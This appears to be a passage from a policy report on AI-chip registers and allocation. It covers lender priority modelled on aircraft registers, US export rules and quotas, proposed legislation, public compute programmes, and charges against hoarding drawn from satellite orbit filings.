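Creditors have an incentive to register because a registered claim is paid before any claim that another creditor registers later or never registers. Suppose the same rule applied to chips. Bank A lends $100,000 against a server on 1 March but doesn't register its claim. Bank B lends $90,000 against the same server on 10 March and registers that day. The borrower then defaults, and the server sells for $120,000. B receives its full $90,000 and A gets the remaining $30,000, even if B knew about A's loan when it lent. If A had registered on 1 March, it would have received $100,000 and B only $20,000.

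A bank can also register before it pays out the loan, and its claim then ranks from the date of that entry. Registering in time also protects the claim if the borrower goes bankrupt. An unregistered loan is still a valid contract between bank and borrower, but other creditors may rank ahead of the bank. A buyer takes the aircraft subject to registered claims and free of unregistered ones, so buyers have good reason to search the register. Nobody has to approve these transactions in advance.

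When a borrower defaults, the creditor can repossess the equipment if the borrower agreed to this in the contract, or can ask a court for an order. Courts must offer quick temporary relief, which can include immobilising the equipment until they settle the dispute. For a cluster, this could mean switching it off or cutting its network links.

Announced loans backed by AI chips exceed $20 billion, according to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). Kruppa's *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups* reports that the London cloud company Fluidstack alone has approval to borrow more than $10 billion. American lenders already file public notices, known as UCC-1 filings, of their claims on chips, according to Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*. These notices are indexed by the borrower's name and need not list serial numbers, so they are a poor way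 to trace a particular chip. Lenders might supply the serial numbers to a chip register if it also gave their claims priority.

But lenders would monitor only part of the market. At $25,000 a chip, $20 billion in loans would buy 800,000 chips, about 4% of the world's 20 million. The estimate is rough because loans pay only part of the price and also pay for other equipment. Lenders also wouldn't monitor smugglers who pay cash.

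Lenders may also care less about the hardware than aircraft financiers do. Wing argues that their real security is the income from customer contracts. The cloud company CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate when the customer is a very large cloud company, and 4.5 to 5.5 points when the customer is weaker, although the chips are much the same. Lenders worry most about the chips' future value, according to 9fin's *Cache flow GPU financings*, so they want to be repaid while the chips are still valuable. The cloud company Lambda must fully repay a $926 million loan, secured on servers and their revenues, by the end of 2030, according to BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*.

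Once the borrower has repaid the loan, the lender has no reason to keep the entry accurate. This is also when the owner is most likely to sell the old chips. Lenders could therefore help track a chip for its first few years, but the office would need another source after that.

A register of financial claims on chips would not replace a register of the chips themselves. Aircraft have both kinds. The international register records financial interests, while national authorities keep separate registers for safety, as legalblog.ie's *Aircraft Finance* explains. The law review note *Does Anyone Have "Actual Knowledge" of What Effects the Cape Town Treaty* describes competing American rules on how to register an interest in an aircraft. The older US law binds someone who knows about an unrecorded sale, but under the treaty that knowledge makes no difference. A law on chip registers would have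 to specify which record prevails when two conflict.

### The 2024 study of a US register

In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis published a study of a possible US policy with two parts, registration by manufacturers and reports of later transfers. The organisation considered registration easy because the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for advanced AI chips, and most other designers kept their chips and rented out computing time.

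This estimate is too low for a register meant to cover all AI chips. A register of chips for sale would have missed Amazon's Trainium2, for example. Belfield's minimum list has six large companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), which is still few enough for one office to deal with.

Convergence Analysis expected much more trouble with transfers. American companies already had to report some transfers of military technology, but the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. Requiring such reports would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers and future AI chips. Convergence Analysis thought allies would object strongly to the expansion. It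 also warned that BIS was badly underfunded, and that a president could order the agency to create the register but would normally need Congress to pay for it.

No US government has adopted the policy, but the rule of 19 November 2026 includes a limited form of transfer reporting, requiring monthly reports on the licence-free shipments to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the four other listed countries. According to Greenberg Traurig, each report must identify every party and the headquarters of its parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS will know how many chips a company received but not which ones. The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, including its members' inventory reports.

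The rule also extends US jurisdiction over foreign companies by covering data-centre operators outside the United States that had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules, and it supported a bill to extend its powers, but the bill has not become law.

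An exporter must also ask foreign data centres how they check their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This lets BIS get information about foreign customers through the suppliers it already regulates.

The US government can already punish some sales between foreign companies. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A global register would add a routine duty to report lawful sales, which would affect far more companies. Malaysia's request for a list of buyers suggests that allies may object less than Convergence Analysis expected if they also receive the data.

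### A national, linked or international register

A national agency is the quickest to set up because it can use existing powers to demand records and impose fines. Its main weakness is tracking foreign sales. If a Malaysian company sells a server to an Indonesian one, the US authorities may hear about it late or not at all. Other governments may also be reluctant to trust a list that Washington controls.

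Linked national registers would let each government collect reports from its own companies, but they would need a common identifier for each chip and a shared procedure for sales across borders. If a company in Malaysia sold a server to one in Indonesia, and Malaysia deleted the server from its register on Monday but Indonesia added it on Friday, it would be missing from both registers for four days. If Indonesia added it before Malaysia deleted it, both countries would count it. The two countries should therefore update their registers at the same time, after both sides have confirmed the sale.

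Belfield proposes a system in which the United States and its allies would track chips from the factory to destruction and audit random entries. Countries that did not follow safety standards, checked by an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would lose access to the latest chips. The system could start with only a few countries, because the leading chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency at first, and that building such institutions may take years or decades. The IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

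OHGOOD would be a single international register, so a cross-border sale would change only one entry. It would still depend on national regulators to investigate and punish companies. The Cape Town Convention is a useful model for the register's legal position. Under it, a supervisory authority appoints the registrar and sets the fees, and the register's files are immune from seizure. The registrar must pay for losses caused by its errors, but not for those caused by false information that users supply.

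Linked registers are the most realistic choice for allies that already share export-control information. An agreement between the United States and China would need an international body, or inspectors from both sides, because neither would accept the other's list without checking it.

### Surveillance, trade secrets and foreign jurisdiction

Critics of Plan A have called its chip controls a global surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the controls would mainly regulate factories, large buyers and data centres. He compares the controls to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which a patient can still buy for about $14 a month. He admits those rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, and he expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

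Alexander argues that ordinary users would not need a licence for a laptop or phone, because these devices don't contain AI chips and are very inefficient for training large models. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5-10% of the world's phones and computers.

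The argument is convincing for a register with a high threshold, but the comparison with medicines is less reassuring than Alexander suggests. Pharmacies enter each patient's purchase in a database that doctors throughout the state can read, so those rules do affect ordinary people. Plan A might also tax or cap consumer hardware if production seemed likely to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The argument would also fail if better algorithms made it necessary to lower the threshold to a single chip.

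Alexander also points out that the Trump administration imposed stricter checks on chip buyers in January 2026 with hardly any protest. The Federal Register text does require buyers to screen their remote customers, but only as a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that Americans would accept such checks on sales at home.

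OHGOOD would protect small buyers by no longer tracking a chip after a low-risk sale. The office would keep only something like the retailer's order number, in case the chip later turned up in a dangerous project. If a large AI company bought the chip back, it would have to report the purchase.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem for the companies that a register would certainly cover. A competitor that knew how many chips an AI developer had ordered and when they would arrive could estimate the size of the developer's next model. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks. Auditors could also send test messages to random chips and measure how quickly they reply,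 which indicates whether a chip is busy but not what it is calculating.

The objection to US jurisdiction is partly about fairness. Belfield accepts that countries could resent a system that allows some countries advanced chips and denies them to others, as some resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that US export controls already affect the whole world market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That is a reasonable answer for a country that expects to qualify, but it gives that country no say over the standards. Linked national registers would answer more of the objection, because companies would report to their own governments.

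### Tiered access and confidential totals

The OHGOOD proposal lists several options for who could read the register: each government for its own territory, all governments in a treaty, approved outside organisations, or everyone. It favours full publication as the starting point, because this would make hidden chips easier to spot and would help researchers. It notes that the IAEA already publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. But reactors are hard to hide, whereas a full chip register would also reveal each company's purchases.

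The aircraft register is open to everyone, but a search certificate concerns one particular object. A chip register could work in the same way for the public and give officials wider access:

| Reader | What the reader could see |
|---|---|
| Anyone who enters a chip's serial number | Whether the chip is registered, reported stolen or pledged to a lender |
| Owner, operator or lender | Full entries for the chips in which they have an interest |
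| National regulator | All entries in its territory |
| Treaty inspectors | National totals, and full entries for the sites they inspect |
| Approved researchers | Data without company names or exact locations |
| General public | National totals |

The buyer of a used server could look up all eight of its chips by serial number before paying, without learning what else the seller owns. The office would have to limit the number of searches, because otherwise anyone could try millions of serial numbers and copy much of the register.

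Even a published total can reveal how many chips one company holds. If companies A and B are the only holders in a country and the government publishes a total of 80,000 H100-equivalents, A can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that B has 50,000. If company C has another 20,000, the published total is 100,000 and A learns only that B and C together have 70,000. A sensible rule is to publish a total only when it covers several holders and no single holder accounts for most of it. The office should also publish infrequently, because a sudden rise just after one company opens a data centre shows roughly how many chips the centre contains.

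Companies could even report a total without revealing their individual holdings to the office. Each company splits its figure into two random numbers that add up to it, one of which may be negative, and sends them to two separate offices:

| Company | Actual holding | Sent to office 1 | Sent to office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 41,000 | −11,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
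| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

The offices publish their sums of 60,000 and 40,000, which add up to the correct total. Neither office can work out a company's holding unless the two share the individual numbers. The method could help governments compare national totals without revealing their companies' holdings. But it can't show whether A left a server out of its figure, and an inspector looking for that server would still need to see A's full entry.

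## Allocating chips by quota, priority or licence

A government that has a record of who holds AI chips can use it to decide who gets more of them. It can set a limit for each country, give domestic buyers priority, judge each sale separately, or award publicly funded computing time by competition. Most of the evidence comes from American export rules, which were mainly meant to keep chips from China, so it is only a rough guide to how a government would ration chips among its own companies.

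### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a US licence to send advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirement where the bureau saw less risk that someone would pass the chips on to China.

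| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Japan, Taiwan, the UK, Germany and Spain | No licence for companies with headquarters in the group, if they certify that they will follow certain conditions |
| Middle group | All countries not in the other two groups | Licences normally granted until the country reaches its quota |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Licences normally refused |

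Whether a buyer needed a licence depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. Poland was in the middle group, along with 16 other members of the European Union, so a Polish company would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Germany, although BIS would normally have granted it.

Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025–2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 chips and stated that a government could double its quota by aligning its export control, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States.

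BIS planned to count only licensed chips against the quota, so small licence-free orders would not reduce it. Each recipient could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year this way, provided it bought them directly from the exporter and not through a distributor.

Operators that met strict security conditions could also get advance approval under the Data Center Validated End User programme. An approved operator from a close-partner country could build almost anywhere, but could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25% outside the close-partner group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A US company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's basic quota.

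Operators from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country. Each approval came with its own allocation, which grew over time:

| Date | Allocation per operator and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single approved operator could have held more than six times its country's basic quota. BIS hoped that the low national quota would encourage companies to seek approval.

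BIS set allocations to keep the operators about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It probably underestimated how fast those clusters would grow. Its allocation for early 2026 was about 120,000 H100s, while Amazon's Indiana campus was due to reach about 670,000 H100-equivalents by then.

### One country's quota worked through

Portugal was in the middle group. The orders in this example are invented:

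| Event | H100s counted | H100s left in the quota |
|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | 0 | 49,900 |
| Cloud company A gets a licence for 20,000 | 20,000 | 29,900 |
| A hospital group buys 1,500 without a licence | 20,000 | 29,900 |
| Cloud company B gets a licence for 25,000 | 45,000 | 4,900 |
| Company C applies for 10,000 and gets 4,900 | 49,900 | 0 |
| Portugal gives security assurances and its quota doubles | 49,900 | 49,900 |
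| B sells 5,000 to a buyer abroad | 44,900 | 54,900 |

If A then became an approved operator, it could have built up 100,000 H100s in Portugal by the end of 2025. New shipments to A would no longer have counted towards Portugal's national total, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It is less clear whether A's original 20,000 would have been subtracted from that total.

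The quota would have been simple to start because BIS would have counted exports from January 2025 onwards, with no need for a census of the chips already in Portugal. Each licence application had to include a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which made it hard for a company to reserve part of the quota for chips it might want later. BIS also planned to publish each country's running total.

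But the rule did little to determine which companies in Portugal should get the chips. Company C received less than half of its order because A and B applied first, regardless of what each company wanted the chips for. A national quota needs a second method for allocating chips within the country, and first come, first served favours companies that can sign large orders quickly.

BIS would have found it harder to track chips leaving a country's total than chips entering it. Under the rule, a chip stopped counting once its owner lost, scrapped, moved or resold it. Purchase orders don't record these events, so BIS would have needed reports from owners to know that B had sold its 5,000 chips. Read literally, the rule also meant that a chip stopped counting when one Portuguese company sold it to another, even though it was still in Portugal. That sale would have required its own licence, which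 would have given BIS a chance to count the chip again.

The rule was also ambiguous about the period each quota covered. It described the quota as a ceiling on the total installed over three years, but elsewhere it told BIS to measure each country's progress towards that ceiling by adding up the licences from a single calendar year. If BIS had reset the count each January, Portugal could have received three times as many chips.

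### The case for and against the quotas

BIS mainly argued that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where exports needed no licence. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, even if its customs officers catch no smugglers. BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in countries where theft and diversion were less likely. The rule put no new restrictions on people elsewhere using the resulting models over the internet.

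The White House also argued that the quota would ensure that foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses had access to American technology. But the quota only set a maximum on sales, and nothing in the rule obliged Nvidia to sell any chips to a country such as Portugal.

Opponents thought the rule would damage the United States' reputation as a supplier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that some countries would turn to China instead. The European Commission objected to the second-tier status the rule gave many countries, and wanted every EU member to be able to buy chips without limits. The Commission had a strong case, because the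 rule put Spain in the top group and Portugal in the middle one, even though goods move freely between them.

BIS never enforced the quotas, so this episode cannot show whether they would have driven buyers to Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

The rule nevertheless stayed on the books for another eighteen months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, considered whether the department should have reported its announcement to Congress. GAO accepted that the rescission was still only a plan, but concluded that the decision not to enforce counted as a rule under the law on congressional review, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule with effect from 19 November 2026,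 which also removed the exception for small orders, according to Holland & Knight. The quotas were supposed to give companies a three-year timetable, but the new administration abandoned them within four months.

The Trump administration planned to negotiate with each country instead, as Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported in May 2025. Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with Saudi Arabia within hours of the change, while Trump was visiting the Middle East.

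A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have fixed some of the terms in advance. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a quick procedure for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and on-site inspections for medium-sized installations. A company with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Such negotiation can adapt to a country's circumstances, but it favours governments that have something to offer. A poor country may have very little to offer, even if its customs service is careful.

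### Putting domestic buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have allocated chips by priority, without a quota. It would have required American chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 chips in a quarter and must fill American orders first. Chinese customers order 40,000. If American customers order 80,000, Chinese customers get the remaining 20,000. If American orders rise to 100,000, Chinese customers get nothing. If American orders fall to 50,000, Chinese customers get all 40,000 and the priority makes no difference.

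This method spares officials from having to forecast demand or revise a quota. It suits a severe shortage that might end soon, because the restriction ends when supply catches up. But American companies could keep chips from foreign rivals by ordering more than they need, unless they had to pay a deposit. The priority also wouldn't help a small American buyer against a large one, because the chipmaker would still decide whether a university or a cloud company got the next delivery.

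The bill came from Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text of the annual defence bill, which they published on 7 December. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the White House. Eastland reported that Nvidia had led the lobbying against the bill.

The idea came up again at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that, and that Huang had called the bill "detrimental". Huang, who had made the remark to reporters a year earlier, said he did not recall it and did not know the details of the bill. His new position makes the bill harder for Nvidia to oppose, but Banks has since moved on to the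 AI Overwatch Act, which would block the best chips outright.

### Case-by-case licences for the H200

Less than six weeks after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, BIS made a similar priority for American buyers a condition of its licences for China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. BIS previously refused such applications as a general policy, and it still does if the exporter cannot provide the required certification.

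The exporter must certify that there are enough chips in the United States. Its sales to China must not delay any American customer's existing or new order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times. The sales also must not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

Both parts of this certification are hard to check. Suppose American customers normally wait 20 weeks for a chip. If orders from China lengthen the wait to 26 weeks, the exporter can't honestly certify that there is no delay. But if a general shortage has already made 26 weeks normal, the same wait is acceptable. The worse the shortage, the easier it is to argue that exports did not cause the delay. To verify the second part, BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made for American customers if the exporter had placed no orders for China.

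The 50% limit on total exports is easier to calculate. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it may ship up to 500,000 to China. The American total counts every chip shipped since the first commercial delivery, including those that customers have since scrapped or sold, so the limit never falls. A server maker that applied for a licence would need Nvidia's sales figures to prove that it was below the limit.

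Exporters must also describe the buyer's security and how the buyer checks its customers, and list any remote users from China and certain other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The test can show that a chip is faster than the exporter declared, but not where the chip will go.

The best argument for individual licences is that officials can consider who will use the chips and how well the buyer will guard them, while a quota treats a hospital and a military contractor alike until someone writes an exception. Licences also create paperwork. BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of work for applicants in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is not believable for a form that requires evidence about world chip production.

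Licensing is also unpredictable for the seller. An exporter that meets every condition can still be refused a licence, and President Trump attached a 25% charge to H200 sales. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland. The quarter before, it had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips.

Oddly, the outcome also depends on where the chips will be used. BIS will consider a Chinese company's application for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but will normally refuse the same company's application for one in Malaysia. The January rule's conditions apply only to exports from the United States to China and Macau.

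### Adding Congress to the decision

The AI Overwatch Act, as Representative Brian Mast and his colleagues introduced it in the House, would let Congress intervene in individual licences. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), chipmakers would still apply to the Commerce Department, but the department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could block an approval by passing a joint resolution in that time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

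Critics such as the activist Laura Loomer complained that the bill would take control of chip exports from the president and give Congress a veto. Newsmax reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a similar criticism. Mast dismissed the complaint as Nvidia's lobbying.

Congress would have less power under this procedure than the critics claim, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bill copies the review of foreign arms sales. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress did not override any of them. In most cases the bill would therefore give Congress a month's delay and a chance to embarrass the administration. It would do little to stop a president determined to sell, but it would make a favoured company's licence harder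 to approve quietly.

The version now before Congress goes further. Eastland describes it as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Such a ban leaves officials nothing to decide, so it isn't clear how much of the House's 30-day review remains.

Support for the measure grew in November 2026, when a scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, led both parties to criticise how the administration had policed chip sales, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent was needed, agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law on 5 December, as Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

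A former congressman argues against the act in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

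The satellite comparison is a fair warning about controls that also apply to friendly countries. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against this act. Huawei's sales grew when the United States had just begun to allow H200s into China, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to favour domestic chips. The figures are also raw chip counts, which don't adjust for how slow Huawei's chips are.

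### Public computing time for selected users

Public programmes usually allocate hours of computing time rather than the chips themselves. Two large programmes, in Europe and India, select users differently.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers together with European governments. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI Factories", centres that offer computing time and technical help to AI developers. The EU's share of the time on each machine matches its share of the cost, and the host countries allocate the rest. Under the rules of 2025, companies chose between three kinds of access:

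| Type of access | Chip-hours | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Up to 5,000 | One eight-chip server for 26 days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 100 chips for three weeks |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | More than 100 chips for three weeks |

Playground applicants receive chip-hours roughly in the order they apply, while experts assess Large Scale projects on their merits. This division of effort is sensible because a mistake in allocating 5,000 chip-hours does little harm, and a long review would take more of a start-up's time than the allocation is worth.

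The IndiaAI Mission, which India's government approved in 2024, contracts private data centres to supply chips and pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 it had secured about 38,000 chips. For its largest awards, it invited companies to propose Indian language models. In April 2025 it chose its first winner, Sarvam AI, from 67 proposals and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. If run continuously, those chips would provide about 18 million chip-hours, 360 times the Fast Lane maximum.

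India's approach can support a model that small, scattered grants could not. It also commits about a tenth of the programme's chips to one company based on a proposal. Officials may choose a national champion for its connections or publicity value, and a losing applicant can't easily prove that its own project was better. Applicants in both programmes have reason to exaggerate how much computing time they need, because they don't pay full price for it.

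### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Room for favouritism | When the recipient no longer needs the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota | Quick until the quota is full | High while the rule lasts | In sorting countries into groups | They free up quota if they leave the country and someone reports it |
| Domestic priority | Quick for domestic buyers | Low for foreign buyers | In the seller's choice among domestic buyers | The buyer can keep them idle |
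| Case-by-case licence | Slow | Low | In every decision | The buyer may need permission to resell them |
| Public competition | Quick for small awards, slow for large ones | Known rules, uncertain results | In the choice of large projects | The computing time returns to the programme |

The speed of an allocation method depends more on the size of the request than on the method's legal form. The Diffusion Rule let small buyers order at once, but even an approved operator from a close-partner country would have had to tell BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre. BIS had committed to deciding on such operators' applications within 30 days, where appropriate. Any allocation system should probably have a fast route for small orders, with a limit per owner so that large buyers can't use it by splitting their orders.

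Predictability matters most to companies that build data centres, because they commit money years before the chips arrive. A published quota is better for them than a licence if they believe the next government will keep it, which few would assume after the Diffusion Rule. A quota set in legislation would be harder to abandon, but also harder to correct if officials misjudged the growth of clusters as badly as BIS seems to have done.

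No method removes favouritism, but some make it easier to detect. Anyone could read the list of 18 close partners and ask why Portugal was missing. Outsiders are much less likely to find out why one company's licence took three weeks and another's took six months. A government that uses licences could publish how long each decision took and its reasons for any refusal, without revealing the size of the order.

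Idle chips are the most neglected problem. Suppose a company receives 10,000 chips under a quota, abandons its project after a year and leaves 6,000 of them switched off. Those chips still count against the national total, so nobody else can import replacements. The company might need them later, and a resale could require a new licence, so it has good reason to keep them. A public programme that allocates computing time could give the unused hours to the next applicant as soon as the project ended.

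## Fees, deposits and rules against hoarding

A government can encourage companies to return unused shares of a quota by charging them for claiming a share, for each year they hold it, or for any part they leave unused. Satellites provide the longest record of what happens when such charges are too low.

### Five kinds of charge

The charges differ in purpose and in how heavily they weigh on large and small holders. The rates in this table are invented, and the chips cost $25,000 each:

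| Charge | Purpose | Rate | Laboratory with 100 chips | Cloud company with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Cover the office's costs | $1,000 per application | $10 per chip | 1 cent per chip |
| Annual holding fee | Discourage holding more than one needs | $50 per chip | $5,000 a year | $5 million a year |
| Refundable deposit | Discourage claims that nobody will use | $500 per chip | $50,000 until installation | $50 million until installation |
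| Charge for unused capacity | Free idle capacity for others | $200 per idle chip | $10,000 a year if half are idle | $10 million a year if half are idle |
| Tax | Raise revenue or reduce purchases | 25% of the price | $625,000 | $625 million |

Only the filing fee is plainly lower per chip for a large company, but the deposit and the charge for idle chips can also burden some owners more than others, even at the same rate. A deposit costs its owner the interest on it. For each $500, a large company that borrows at 5% pays $25 a year, and a start-up that borrows at 15% pays $75. The charge for idle chips is easier on a cloud company, which can rent out its spare hours, than on a laboratory that runs one big experiment every few months. Exempting each owner's first 100 chips would spare the laboratory and cost the government almost nothing, as long as a company and its subsidiaries count as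 one owner.

### How Tonga claimed positions in orbit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the world's register of radio frequencies and their associated satellite orbits. Governments file plans on behalf of satellite operators, negotiate with other countries whose systems might suffer interference, and then notify the ITU, which records the result. Priority depends largely on the order of filing, so later applicants have to work around earlier claims.

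The most valuable satellite positions used to be in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) reports that satellites on the same frequencies had to be two degrees apart, which left room for 180. Any government could reserve a vacant position at no cost and without showing that it could pay for a satellite.

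Mats Nilson, an American businessman, saw the opportunity. He had been chief strategic planner at INTELSAT, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and knew that it had neglected to claim orbital positions over Asia and the Pacific. He had also dealt with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was stricter than the ITU. In 1985 the FCC had withdrawn his company's permission for two positions because it lacked the capital to use them. In 1987 he began lobbying the king of Tonga, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people, to file claims with the ITU.

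The government formed a company called Tongasat to do this in 1988, according to Moala's *Satellite Development in Tonga*. Accounts of Tonga's first claims differ. Van Fossen reports that Tonga registered 16 positions in March 1990, almost 9% of the world's total. Tongasat's marketing director, in Tupou and Kupu's *Telecommunications and Pacific Health* (2000), says Tonga filed for 27 in 1988. Both agree that Tonga gave up all but six and later added three.

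Tongasat hoped to rent out each position for about $2 million a year. One customer was Rimsat, an American company that bought cheap Russian satellites after the Soviet Union collapsed. In August 1993 an old Russian satellite moved into Tonga's position at 134° East under the name Tonga Star 1 and began commercial service the next month.

INTELSAT accused Tonga of financial speculation. The accusation was partly fair, since Tonga had no satellites of its own and never denied that it meant to lease the orbital positions. But the positions had been empty, and van Fossen found that broadcasting and telephone services through them were considerably cheaper than the established ones. Speculators can put a neglected resource to use, but they also collect rent on something the user could have claimed for free. Van Fossen judged that most of the benefit went to Tonga's ruling elite.

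Tongasat has since lost its exclusive right to file for Tonga, but the country is still a convenient place to make a claim. In October 2023 SpaceX filed through Tonga for a network of 29,988 satellites (de Selding 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*).

### Deadlines, proof of use and milestones

The ITU first responded by charging for filings received on or after 8 November 1998. Its members kept the charge from becoming a deterrent. Their rules limited it to the cost of the service and prohibited revenue or profit, according to Satellite Today (2004). The current fee schedule, ITU's *Décision 482* (2025), still states that the fee is not a tax on users of the spectrum.

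Deadlines were more effective. A government has seven years to bring a recorded frequency into use, or the ITU can cancel the entry. In 2009 the ITU asked its members to remove entries for "paper satellites", which existed only in the filings. *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu 2018) explains that this led to the removal of 145 networks, or 45% of those investigated. These unused entries had stayed on the register until somebody checked.

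The rules were weak on proof of use. The ITU had no agreed definition of "bringing into use" until 2012, and by custom it does not contest a government's word. Iran reported that it was using a satellite at the 26° East orbital position. The ITU's board had no evidence that the satellite existed and suspected that a series of other satellites had been used in its place, but it let the entry stand. France, which was next in line, had to share the frequencies with Iran and Saudi Arabia.

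Holders can also keep a claim through token use. Tongasat bought an old satellite and moved it to the orbital position at 70° East, and sceptics considered it a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the position back, according to Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003).

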